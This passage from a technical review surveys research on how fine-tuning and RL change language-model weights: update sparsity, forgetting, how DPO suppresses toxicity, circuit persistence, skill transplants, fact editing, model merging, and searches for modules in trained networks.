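The few visible changes were spread across about 94% to 95% of the model's weight tensors (its separate blocks of weights). In the 30-billion-parameter model, which is a mixture of experts, almost 98% of the expert tensors changed in every one of ten consecutive updates. However, the same individual weights tended to change repeatedly. By the tenth update, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier update.

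This recurrence helps explain why the share of changed weights grows slowly. The figures for one step and for a whole run answer different questions, and neither predicts the other without knowing how often weights move back and forth:

| Training | Format | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| One RL update (Hu, Zhao and colleagues) | float32 | over 99.4% |
| One RL update (Hu, Zhao and colleagues) | bfloat16 | 0.6% to 0.7% |
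| One RL step (Miahi and Belilovsky) | bfloat16 | about 1% |
| 32 RL steps (Miahi and Belilovsky) | bfloat16 | less than 3% |
| Whole RL run (*The Path Not Taken*) | bfloat16 | 8% to 64% |
| Whole SFT run (*The Path Not Taken*) | bfloat16 | typically 81% to 99% |

### Zero gradients, and cause or amplifier

Later evidence contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues' statement that the unchanged weights receive no gradient update. *The Path Not Taken* found that raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. If the gradients were zero, those weights would have stayed unchanged at any learning rate. Direct measurements by Miahi and Belilovsky agree, although they come from different models.

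Adam moves a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient by about the learning rate, so small gradients do not fully explain the sparsity either. Large weights and weights whose gradients keep reversing direction are the most likely to look unchanged.

The other dispute is over what causes the sparsity. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute it to the use of bfloat16. *The Path Not Taken* argues that the bias in location causes the sparsity and that precision amplifies it. Its training software keeps the optimiser's running averages and adds up gradients in float32, so the paper concludes that precision alone cannot explain the sparsity.

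Both explanations can be right, because rounding sets how far a weight must move before its stored value changes, and the consistency of the gradients determines which weights move that far. One of the paper's runs made 1,200 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. If every update moved a weight by about that amount in the same direction, the total would be roughly 0.0012. That is about 20 times the 0.00006 that is half the gap between stored values near 0.02. If the directions were random, the moves would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be √1,200 × 0.000001, or 0.000035, which is too small to change the stored value of most weights of that size.

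The float32 test shows that rounding explains why so many weights do not change at all. Rounding does not fully explain why the same weights change in different runs, because the gradients must also push some weights more consistently than others. One could test for a bias independent of rounding by training in float32 and checking whether the largest changes fall in the same stripes.

### What survives of the premise

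The argument from dense updates assumes that the optimiser changes nearly every parameter at every step. In these RL runs, nearly all the float32 master weights change at each step, but many of the bfloat16 weights that the model computes with do not. When the software stores only the bfloat16 weights, the assumption is therefore false.

This weakens the interference version of the argument less than one might expect from the percentages. A weight whose bfloat16 value stays the same cannot alter any output, so about 99% of weights contribute nothing to interference at a given step. But a weight that changes moves by the full gap between adjacent bfloat16 values, which near 0.02 is about 40 times the size of a typical update. With a master copy, rounding mostly delays small changes and applies them later in larger jumps.

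The delay also makes it harder to connect a changed weight to a behaviour. A weight's jump during a step on arithmetic may result from dozens of earlier steps on other subjects, with the arithmetic step adding only the last small change. The weights that visibly change in that step therefore can't be taken as the set that arithmetic training affects.

Rounding also matters much less in pretraining, when a model acquires most of its abilities. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, pretraining uses learning rates 100 to 1,000 times higher than RL does. At 100 times the rate in their experiments, a typical step is 0.0003, nearly four times the size needed to change a weight of 0.02. The sparsity of RL updates is therefore a poor objection to the premise in pretraining, where the premise matters most.

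### What predicts forgetting

Counting changed weights shows only indirectly whether training disturbs other behaviours. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this directly. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss on the benchmarks, while SFT reached similar scores only with substantial forgetting.

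To find out what determines forgetting, they built a toy version of the problem that was quick enough to run hundreds of times. A small network first learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained on digits alone, while they measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. In the digit task, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so the network could call a 4 a "0" or an "8". Many different sets of output probabilities therefore solved the task perfectly.

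The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' output distributions on the new task. In the toy task, a single curve based on this divergence alone fitted both RL and SFT, with an R² of 0.96. Measures of how far the weights moved did worse there, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58, as did changes in the network's internal activity, at 0.52 to 0.55. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

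Neither sparsity nor rank predicted forgetting. The comparison gives no R² for either, presumably because every update was dense and had full rank, leaving no variation to correlate with forgetting. This is not the same as finding a low correlation among models that differed in sparsity. But forgetting varied widely even though all the updates were dense, so sparsity is not what distinguishes training that causes forgetting from training that doesn't.

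Two interventions support the role of the output shift in forgetting. In one, the researchers calculated which correct labels would require the smallest shift and used them for SFT. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained with RL. In the other, SFT on answers from an RL-trained network gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on what the network learned to output, not on whether it was trained with SFT or RL.

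The digit task also illustrates why RL tends to make small shifts. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.3 and the odd digits 0.2 in total. The nearest perfect solution sets the odd digits to zero and rescales the rest, to 0.625 for "4" and 0.375 for "8". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL converges to this kind of nearest solution. One of their SFT versions instead labelled every even digit "0", so the network had to shift probability from both "4" and "8" to "0".

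Shenfeld and colleagues also compared individual training steps with the gradient for the clothing task. Steps that shifted the digit outputs more tended to point more in the direction that worsened clothing classification. This links the output shift to interference between gradients, but they acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why a larger shift on a new task damages old skills.

The relationship may not be general. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it does not always hold, though the paper agrees that RL forgets less because it trains on answers from the current model. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on an arithmetic game, SFT on another model's answers raised accuracy on the game by 25.5 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4. RL raised accuracy by 60.4 points and the average on other tasks by 0.5. SFT on the original model's answers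 still caused severe forgetting, but SFT caused little or none when the model being trained generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

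## What fine-tuning changes in function when it changes most of the weights

Researchers compare a model's mechanisms before and after fine-tuning to find out what changed. The exclusion version of the argument predicts that they will find no separable mechanisms. The interference version predicts that training on one task will disturb the mechanisms used for other tasks.

The comparisons rely on several tests of where a behaviour is located, and each supports a different conclusion:

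| Test | Method | A positive result shows | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | Compare each weight before and after training | Where training moved the weights | Whether those changes affect the behaviour |
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to read a quantity from the model's internal activity | The information is present | Whether the model uses it |
| Ablation or pruning | Remove a component | The behaviour depends on it | What else depends on it |
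| Activation patching | Copy a component's activity from one run or model into another | That activity can change the behaviour | Which weights produced the activity |
| Weight transplant | Copy some fine-tuned weights into the original model | Those weights are enough, given the rest of the model | Whether other weights would also do |

### Steering round toxic components

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They focused on the MLP layers, where each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. The neuron's activation, m = σ(k·x), depends on how well its input x matches the key. The neuron then adds m times v to the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Some value vectors push the model towards insults and swear words. To find them, Lee and colleagues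 trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe.

On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and every part of the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The value vectors that promote toxic text remained, but their neurons became less active because small changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the key vectors that activate them.

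For example, suppose a toxic neuron has the key k = (1, 0) and outputs k·x when that is positive and zero otherwise. For the input x = (0.5, 1), its activation is 0.5. If 6,000 earlier neurons each lower the first component of x by 0.0001, x becomes (−0.1, 1) and the toxic neuron outputs zero, although its own weights have not changed.

Lee and colleagues then multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text stayed the same. The dense update had therefore left the mechanism for producing toxic text in place, in a few identifiable neurons. The change that suppressed toxicity was harder to locate because it consisted of small shifts throughout the model.

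Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, showed that reduced activity in toxic neurons explains only a small part of DPO's effect. In four original models, including GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.1 8B, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity they had after DPO. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In Llama, DPO cut the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing only those neurons cut it to 0.488.

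The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it the opposite way. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups and found that patching all four reduced it about as much as DPO did, or more. This is weak evidence that the groups are special, since together they contain all the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity and none of the others.

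The two papers' findings are compatible. Amplifying seven neurons is enough to make the model toxic again, but quietening such neurons is not the main way DPO made it less toxic. Directions also work better than neurons as a description here. Subtracting a single toxicity direction from Llama's last layer reduced the score to 0.335, a drop about three fifths as large as DPO's.

### What happens to existing circuits

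A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit that lets Llama 7B keep track of objects. The model read a description of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and had to complete "Box F contains the". By patching one connection at a time, they identified 72 attention heads. Some find the position of the right object in the text, others pass that position on, and the rest use it to fetch the object. When they replaced the output of each head outside this set with its average, accuracy stayed at 66%.

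They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model:

| Model | Full model | Original 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 66% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| Fully fine-tuned on arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Prakash and colleagues report that the original circuit recovers at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' performance, while random sets of heads score at most 1%, so the circuit survived fine-tuning. But it accounts for less than half of the 16-point improvement from arithmetic training. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original heads and performed the same functions.

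In another test, they copied the activity of the object-fetching heads from the arithmetic models into the original model, which raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level. Evidently, the models still represented the information in compatible ways after full fine-tuning. But the copied activity also carries the effects of changes in earlier layers, so the improvement may not come from changes to those heads' weights.

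Training on arithmetic improved the model's object tracking by strengthening the existing mechanism, so this is a case of helpful interference.

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks at which the original models did badly, such as finding least common multiples. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B with LoRA and repeatedly extracted a circuit made up of the 5% of connections that most affected the model's answers. The circuit's components stayed much the same, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Most of the connections that appeared or disappeared were in the middle layers.

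Wang and colleagues contrast this with the earlier finding that fine-tuning only adds components. Part of the difference between components and connections is probably built into the measure, because a component can remain in a circuit while many of its connections change. The original model's circuit is also hard to interpret because, although it reproduced about 78% or more of that model's behaviour on each task, much of that behaviour consisted of wrong answers. Still, the result limits how far the finding from Prakash and colleagues can be generalised. Fine-tuning may mostly strengthen a mechanism that already works, and change more connections when it has to build one.

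### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined whether fine-tuning removes an old ability or only hides it. They trained small models to count letters in artificial strings, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's, as it had learned to do in pretraining, and adding one.

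After this training, the models did badly when asked to count a's, but pruning between 5 and 15 neurons restored that ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call the added part a "wrapper". The fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where f is the old computation and g is the wrapper, which the pruned neurons carry out. Ordinary training had produced a small removable part even though nothing confined its changes.

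They ran a more realistic test on models that write children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. They then retrained the models to write twists and compared them with a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. Several of the fine-tuned models were still writing many twists before retraining, so their quick recovery means little. The fairest comparison uses the two fine-tuned models that started retraining with twists in 12% of their stories, the same share as the control. After 30 steps of retraining, their shares were 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they were 69% and 81%, compared with 44%.

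The wrapper result has limits. The pruning experiment worked best when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, and the data contained a shortcut that rewarded reusing the old ability. Higher learning rates could change the underlying computation. Lee and colleagues found no compact wrapper in GPT-2, where the change was spread over many layers. They suggest the difference may come from DPO's penalty for moving the model's output probabilities, which discourages large local changes. In both cases, though, the old ability remained after fine-tuning removed the behaviour that had revealed it.

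### Where preference training leaves its traces

The changes that preference training makes to the weights do have a pattern. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, compared 14 fine-tuned models with the seven original models from which they came. For the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each token pays to the others, they measured how much of the change ΔW responds to the strongest directions in the matrix's input:

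(‖ΔW Π‖² / ‖ΔW‖²) / (k/d),

where d is the number of input dimensions and Π keeps only the k = 50 directions with the most activity. A change in random directions would score about 1. The query and key matrices scored 2.08 on average. The matrices that write the results of attention and MLP layers back to the residual stream scored only 1.10 when compared with the directions that most affect the next-token scores.

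Ruscio and Thompson found the same pattern in the query and key matrices after other kinds of training, so it doesn't show that preference training works by changing what the model attends to. In Pythia 410M, these matrices scored 3.30 for changes made late in pretraining. In short runs from a common starting point, they scored 6.9 for continued training on ordinary text, 3.5 for SFT and 3.7 for DPO. The DPO run had not learned its preferences reliably, choosing the preferred answer only 46% to 55% of the time, so the pattern can appear without the behaviour that DPO is meant to teach.

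Whatever the training objective, the gradient for a weight matrix is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal and x is the matrix's input. A few directions dominate the inputs, so the change to the matrix is concentrated in those directions. When Ruscio and Thompson shuffled which error signal went with which input, the gradient was just as concentrated. Adam then roughly halved the concentration. The pattern therefore reflects the model's activations and the optimiser more than what the model is being trained to learn.

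The pattern is also weak. With 4,096 dimensions, a score of 2 means that 2.4% of the squared change lies in the 50 main directions, compared with the 1.2% expected by chance.

They also tested whether learning has to happen where these traces appear. With the same number of trainable parameters, LoRA on the query and key matrices alone achieved 83% of the loss improvement from LoRA on all the matrices, and LoRA on the output matrices alone achieved 98%. The places where unrestricted training changes a model are therefore a poor guide to where the model can learn.

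### Transplanting a skill

A transplant tests directly whether a few of the changed weights are enough. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has roughly 100 million parameters, on 13 classification tasks. They then built a new model from the original weights θ_pre and the fine-tuned weights θ_ft:

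θ = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre,

where γ is 1 for the weights to transplant and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A search on the task's training data chose which weights to transplant, up to 0.01% of the total, or fewer than 8,500. The new model received no further training.

On single-sentence tasks, average accuracy was 91.3% after the transplant and 92.0% with all the fine-tuned weights. On tasks that compare two sentences, it was 80.9% and 84.3%. Panigrahi and colleagues summarise this as recovering more than 95% of performance, but the share can be lower when measured as improvement over guessing. In one yes-or-no task, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%, so the transplant kept 91% of the improvement.

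Fine-tuning the other 99.99% of the weights seems to have made the model slightly more accurate and much more overconfident. On the two-sentence tasks, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 13.2 percentage points with all the fine-tuned weights and 3.6 after the transplant.

This is the most direct evidence so far against inferring that a skill is spread across a network because the weight changes are. But the search may have contributed to the transplanted models' performance, since choosing 8,500 weights out of 100 million to suit a task is a form of training, even if the values come from an earlier run. In the test's favour, the transplanted models gave the same answer as the fully fine-tuned ones about nine times out of ten, and random selections of weights did much worse. The test still doesn't show that the chosen weights are necessary, which would require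 resetting them in the fine-tuned model and seeing whether the skill disappeared.

These results came from plain stochastic gradient descent. After fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a common version of Adam, no comparably small set of weights worked unless training penalised the total distance the weights moved. The two optimisers reached similar accuracy, so whether a skill can be localised in individual weights depends on both the skill and how the model learned it.

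Panigrahi and colleagues then trained one model on eight tasks together and looked for a separate set of weights for each task. The sets hardly overlapped, but this means little, because random sets of that size would hardly overlap either. Transplanting one task's set improved performance on that task and a few similar ones, such as another test of sentiment, but not on the rest. Combining the sets for several tasks kept about 70% of the improvement on those tasks. These selective effects are evidence of modularity in parameters, and they also appeared when the model was trained with AdamW.

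### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the intuitive assumption that correcting a false fact in a model requires first finding where the model stores it. The test used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activity. In their example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
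2. Add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Restore the original activity in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Layers that restore more of the probability seem to carry more of the fact. Hase and colleagues then applied ROME, which rewrites a fact with a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix, at different layers. If knowing where a fact is located helped with editing it, the edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing had found the fact.

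Tracing where a model stores a fact barely helped predict how well edits to that fact worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The result held for other models, measures of success and ways of locating facts. Even with an editing task redesigned to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

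One reason may be that ROME achieved at least 96% of the maximum possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This near-uniform success is important because it means that one can overwrite a fact at a layer where tracing finds little sign of it. Hase and colleagues suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

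Tracing shows which activity carries a fact while the model produces an answer, whereas editing shows which weights can change that answer. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the fact was stored in the edited weights. Failing to find a single location for a fact also does not show that it cannot be corrected. This somewhat weakens the practical force of the argument from dense updates, which tends to treat the lack of a location as a barrier to editing.

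An edit can also change many weights and still be selective. Ruscio and Thompson weakened the output matrices in every layer of Pythia 410M along a direction associated with a chosen word. This cut the word's probability to about 2% of its former value but clearly damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text. When they used only the part of that direction outside the 50 directions to which the next-token scores are most sensitive, the probability fell to about a quarter of its former value and the damage was too small to measure. Both edits were dense, and the difference in side effects came from their direction.

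### Merging as a test of independence

If separate training runs produce independent changes, one should be able to add them together. Model merging does this with models that share a starting point θ₀:

θ = θ₀ + α(δ₁ + δ₂),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the weight changes from the two runs and α sets their strength. With α = ½, the result is the average of the two models. RL-trained models look like good candidates, because their updates are sparse and nearly at right angles to each other.

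*Sparsity Curse* reports that some fine-tuned models merge badly. One experiment averaged DeepScaleR, trained on mathematics, with DeepCoder, trained on programming. Both runs had changed 18.45% of the weights and moved only 1.92% in opposite directions. Yet the merged model solved 15.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 32.9% for DeepScaleR and 36.6% for DeepCoder.

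Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics from the same starting model scored 72.5% and 80.1% on a set of mathematics problems. The starting model scored 71.5%, and averaging the two trained models' weights produced a model that scored 63.0%. Averaging halves each model's change to the starting weights, which might be expected to lose part of each improvement. The drop below the starting model's score shows that combining the changes did more than weaken them.

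Two fine-tuning updates can interfere when added together even if they change different weights. Suppose a linear model has two weights, and one run raises only the first by 1 while another raises only the second by 1. The updates are at right angles, but for the input (1, 1), each raises the output by 1, so together they raise it by 2. If the correct output was 1 higher than before, either update alone would produce it, but their sum overshoots. Averaging the updates would fix this example, but it may not fix a real network, where later layers also respond nonlinearly to the outputs of earlier ones.

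Much of the damage seems to come from a small share of the weights. When the two runs moved a weight in opposite directions, the paper's own merging method keeps only the change from the model whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, 5.6% of the weights had such conflicts. The full method raised the merged model's score from 63.0% to 70.8%, still slightly below the starting model's score. Without the step that resolves these conflicts, the score reached only 63.5%.

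Some of the measured loss may be due to the format of the answers. DeepCoder scored 57.3% on the harder of two mathematics tests but 4.8% on the easier one, which suggests that the scoring missed correct answers written in an unexpected format. A merged model could lose points for the same reason.

The contrast with SFT is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. Averaging two SFT models with 7 billion parameters produced a model that outscored both on mathematics. With 1.5 billion parameters, however, every method of merging two SFT models produced a model that scored below the average of the two originals on the harder test. The paper acknowledges that SFT and RL models with the same starting point are hard to find, so the comparisons also reflect differences in training data.

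Merging the RL models is a stricter test than the transplants by Panigrahi and colleagues, in which sets of weights combined fairly well. Those sets came from one model trained on all eight tasks together, so the changes for each task developed alongside the changes for the others. Each RL model was trained alone, and nothing in its training favoured changes that would still work when combined with another model's.

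## Looking for modules in networks trained with dense updates

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows how a later change affected its structure, but most of that structure comes from the original training. Other researchers have searched trained networks for modules directly. Nothing in the training of these networks assigned particular behaviours to particular parts, so any module in them is a counterexample to the exclusion version of the argument. The likelihood version is harder to test because it concerns how common modules are, and the answer depends on what counts as one:

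| Method | What it divides | What counts as a module | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Neurons | A group with strong links inside and weak links outside | Image classifiers, many of them pruned |
| Weight masks | Individual weights | The weights that one task needs | Small networks for arithmetic, commands and images |
| Circuits | Neurons, attention heads or layers | Parts that reproduce the model's behaviour on one task | Mostly small transformers |
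| Parameter decomposition | Directions in the weight matrices | Components that one can remove whenever an input does not need them | A language model with 67 million parameters |

### Groups of connected neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules using only a network's weights. They treated each neuron as a point and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of the link between two points. An algorithm called spectral clustering then split the points into groups. The score for a split, called its n-cut, adds up the following fraction over all the groups:

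(strength of links leaving the group) / (total strength of links at the group's neurons).

A link inside the group counts twice in the total, once for each end. If a group's internal links have a total strength of 3 and its outside links a total strength of 4, the group adds 4/(2 × 3 + 4), or 0.4, to the n-cut. A lower n-cut means the groups are better separated.

Uneven weights can produce clusters by chance, especially after pruning, which sets the weakest weights to zero. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer many times and compared the real network with the shuffled copies.

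The most quoted figure comes from an earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which reports that pruned networks were often more modular than about 99.7% of comparable random ones. The networks were small image classifiers with 90% of their weights pruned, and "99.7%" means that a network was more clustered than all 320 of its shuffled copies. This was true of 7 of the 10 networks trained on handwritten digits, all 10 trained on pictures of clothing, and only 1 of the 10 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than every one of their copies. When training included dropout, which randomly turns off neurons, 29 of the 30 networks were more clustered than all their copies.

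The percentage shows that the clustering is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it is strong. The researchers split each network into four groups, so dividing the n-cut by four gives the average share of a group's link strength that goes to other groups. For the digit networks trained without dropout, that share was 50%, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. Dropout lowered it to 46%. The researchers call the networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

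Gradient steps alone did not create the clusters. After pruning, networks trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn, were no more clustered than their shuffled copies. When the set of random images was small enough to memorise, all ten networks that memorised it passed the test, but only after pruning. Before pruning, they were no more clustered than untrained networks.

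Networks can be clustered without pruning. Filan and colleagues tested six large classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and found each more clustered than 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. But a medium-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 was typically no more clustered than its shuffled copies unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning.

A cluster of strongly connected neurons does not necessarily have a distinct function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) silenced one cluster at a time within a layer and compared the damage to performance with that from silencing 19 random groups of the same size. An unusually large number of clusters were important, though clusters were not always more important than random groups on average. Neurons in the same cluster also tended to respond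 to similar image features, but not to the same class of object. These results suggest some division of labour, but not one that would let someone remove a network's ability to recognise a single class, such as cats, by removing a cluster.

Clustering also treats each neuron as a unit, so a poor score is only weak evidence against modularity in function.

### Weights that serve one task

Two functions may use the same neurons but different weights. To detect this, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched for the individual weights that a task needs:

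1. Train a network on the whole problem, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a probability of staying in the network, starting at 0.9.
3. Train these probabilities on one task alone, with a penalty that pushes them towards zero. In each trial, a weight either stays as it is or disappears, so the search cannot adjust its value.
4. Keep the weights whose probability ends above 0.5 and remove the rest.

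In the first experiment, networks learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The weights for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between, so the operations were partly separate. In an ordinary feedforward network, keeping only the weights for one operation made the network perform that operation even when the input specified the other. Doing the same in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that the operations were more intertwined.

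In the second experiment, networks had to perform the same operation twice, computing a + b and c + d with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. Csordás and colleagues found the weights for the first sum and removed them. In the LSTM, accuracy on the first sum fell from 100% to 2%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum had the opposite effect. Sternberg proposed such pairs of selective influences as evidence for modules, and here they appear at the level of individual weights. The feedforward network was less cleanly divided. Removing its weights for the first sum left it with 20% accuracy on that sum and 94% on the second.

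Searching for a subset of weights is itself a form of training, which was a concern with the transplanted skills in the previous section. That training cannot explain this result, because the search for the first sum's weights did not involve the second sum.

These networks have modular parameters, but they learned addition twice, where an engineer would have reused it. Weight sharing between two tasks depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because the same weights must both carry data to the right place and transform it.

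The divisions can also be finer than the rules a person would use. The researchers trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They then searched for the weights needed for a set of examples in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while the other commands also appeared in combinations. With only those weights, the network did badly on combinations that included "jump", though the same rules govern all the combinations. The full network had evidently been using extra weights for the "jump" combinations.

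Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 had weights specific to individual classes. When the search used only nine of the ten classes, accuracy on the missing class fell sharply and accuracy on the others hardly changed. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to mistake airplanes for birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

Csordás and colleagues note that this last finding assumes a network with enough capacity for its data. In another experiment, they trained a network on a series of tasks and froze the weights each task used. The tasks shared few weights until the unfrozen weights ran out. A language model has to store far more relative to its size, so it may have less room to give each function its own weights.

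### Circuits, and how well they pass strict tests

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, asked whether related skills in one transformer use related circuits. They trained a model with 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or repeating its last symbol. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of neuron outputs that would reproduce the model's answers when they replaced every other output with its average value.

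Each circuit scored at least 0.90 out of 1 for reproducing the model's behaviour on its own operation. The circuits were also selective. When the task was to swap the first and last symbols, the copying circuit mostly kept copying, so it scored 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers.

Most pairs of circuits shared 20% to 30% of the neuron outputs that were in at least one of the two. The largest kept 39% of the outputs, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 24% on this measure. Smaller sets would overlap less by chance, so related circuits probably do share parts, but the overlap alone is modest evidence of reuse.

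Combining circuits gave more direct evidence. Neither the circuit for repeating a whole string nor the one for reversing it could repeat just the last symbol, but the two together did so with 78% accuracy. Other combinations reduced accuracy. The reversing circuit reversed 96% of strings correctly on its own, but only 45% when joined with the swapping circuit. Part of this loss may be due to the method, which fills in missing outputs with averages from only one of the two tasks. Mondorf and colleagues also found that replacing missing outputs with zero produced noticeably different circuits, so a circuit's boundaries depend partly on how researchers remove the rest of the network.

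Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit alone and the full model are equally likely to do better than each other.
- **Independence:** after one removes the circuit, how well the rest of the model does on an example is unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
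- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit matters more than an irrelevant connection added at random.

Of the six published circuits tested, two were in models whose weights a compiler had written to carry out a known program, and both passed every test. None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the other two tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for identifying a sentence's indirect object and for choosing a later year than the one in the prompt passed none of the three.

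These failures show that the circuits are not exact modules, but the tests are stricter than the definition of a module used here, which allows removal to have a small effect. Shi and colleagues found that the circuits were still very different from random parts of the model. They could also remove 20% of the connections from two of the circuits with little effect, so better searches might find circuits that come closer to passing the tests.

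### Splitting the weights into components

Shi and colleagues tested circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, which may be the wrong units. Parameter decomposition searches for both the units and the behaviours that depend on them. In the two-weight model, for example, it would split the trained weights into (0.8, 0.6), which only behaviour A needs, and (−0.6, 0.8), which only behaviour B needs.

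*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three aims for splitting a network's weights into components. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for each input, and each component should be simple, meaning that it spans few matrices and has low rank. Until recently, researchers had applied this approach mainly to toy models.

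Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a complete language model. Their method, developed mainly at the AI company Goodfire, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of column-times-row products, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. Train a second network to predict how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 to 1.
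3. Shrink the subcomponents that matter less. A subcomponent with importance 1 must stay whole, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish.
4. Train the subcomponents and the second network so that the model's output changes as little as possible, both when the shrinking is random and when an adversary chooses it to do the most damage.
5. Penalise the total importance, and add a further penalty for subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

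The adversary is meant to expose effects that cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both doesn't change the output, so both seem unnecessary, but removing only one shifts the output by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on ordinary text and then decomposed its 24 weight matrices. They left out the embedding table, which holds more than half of the parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and processing a token required 205 of these on average, or 2.1%. The number used stayed about the same in further runs with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, which suggests that it depends on the model and not just on the settings.

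Since the method rewards using few subcomponents, the low percentage means little unless the reduced model still works. Using only the subcomponents with non-zero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, so the probability of the correct next token was typically about a fifth lower. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after only 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore captures much of what the model does, but not the finer improvements from the rest of its training.

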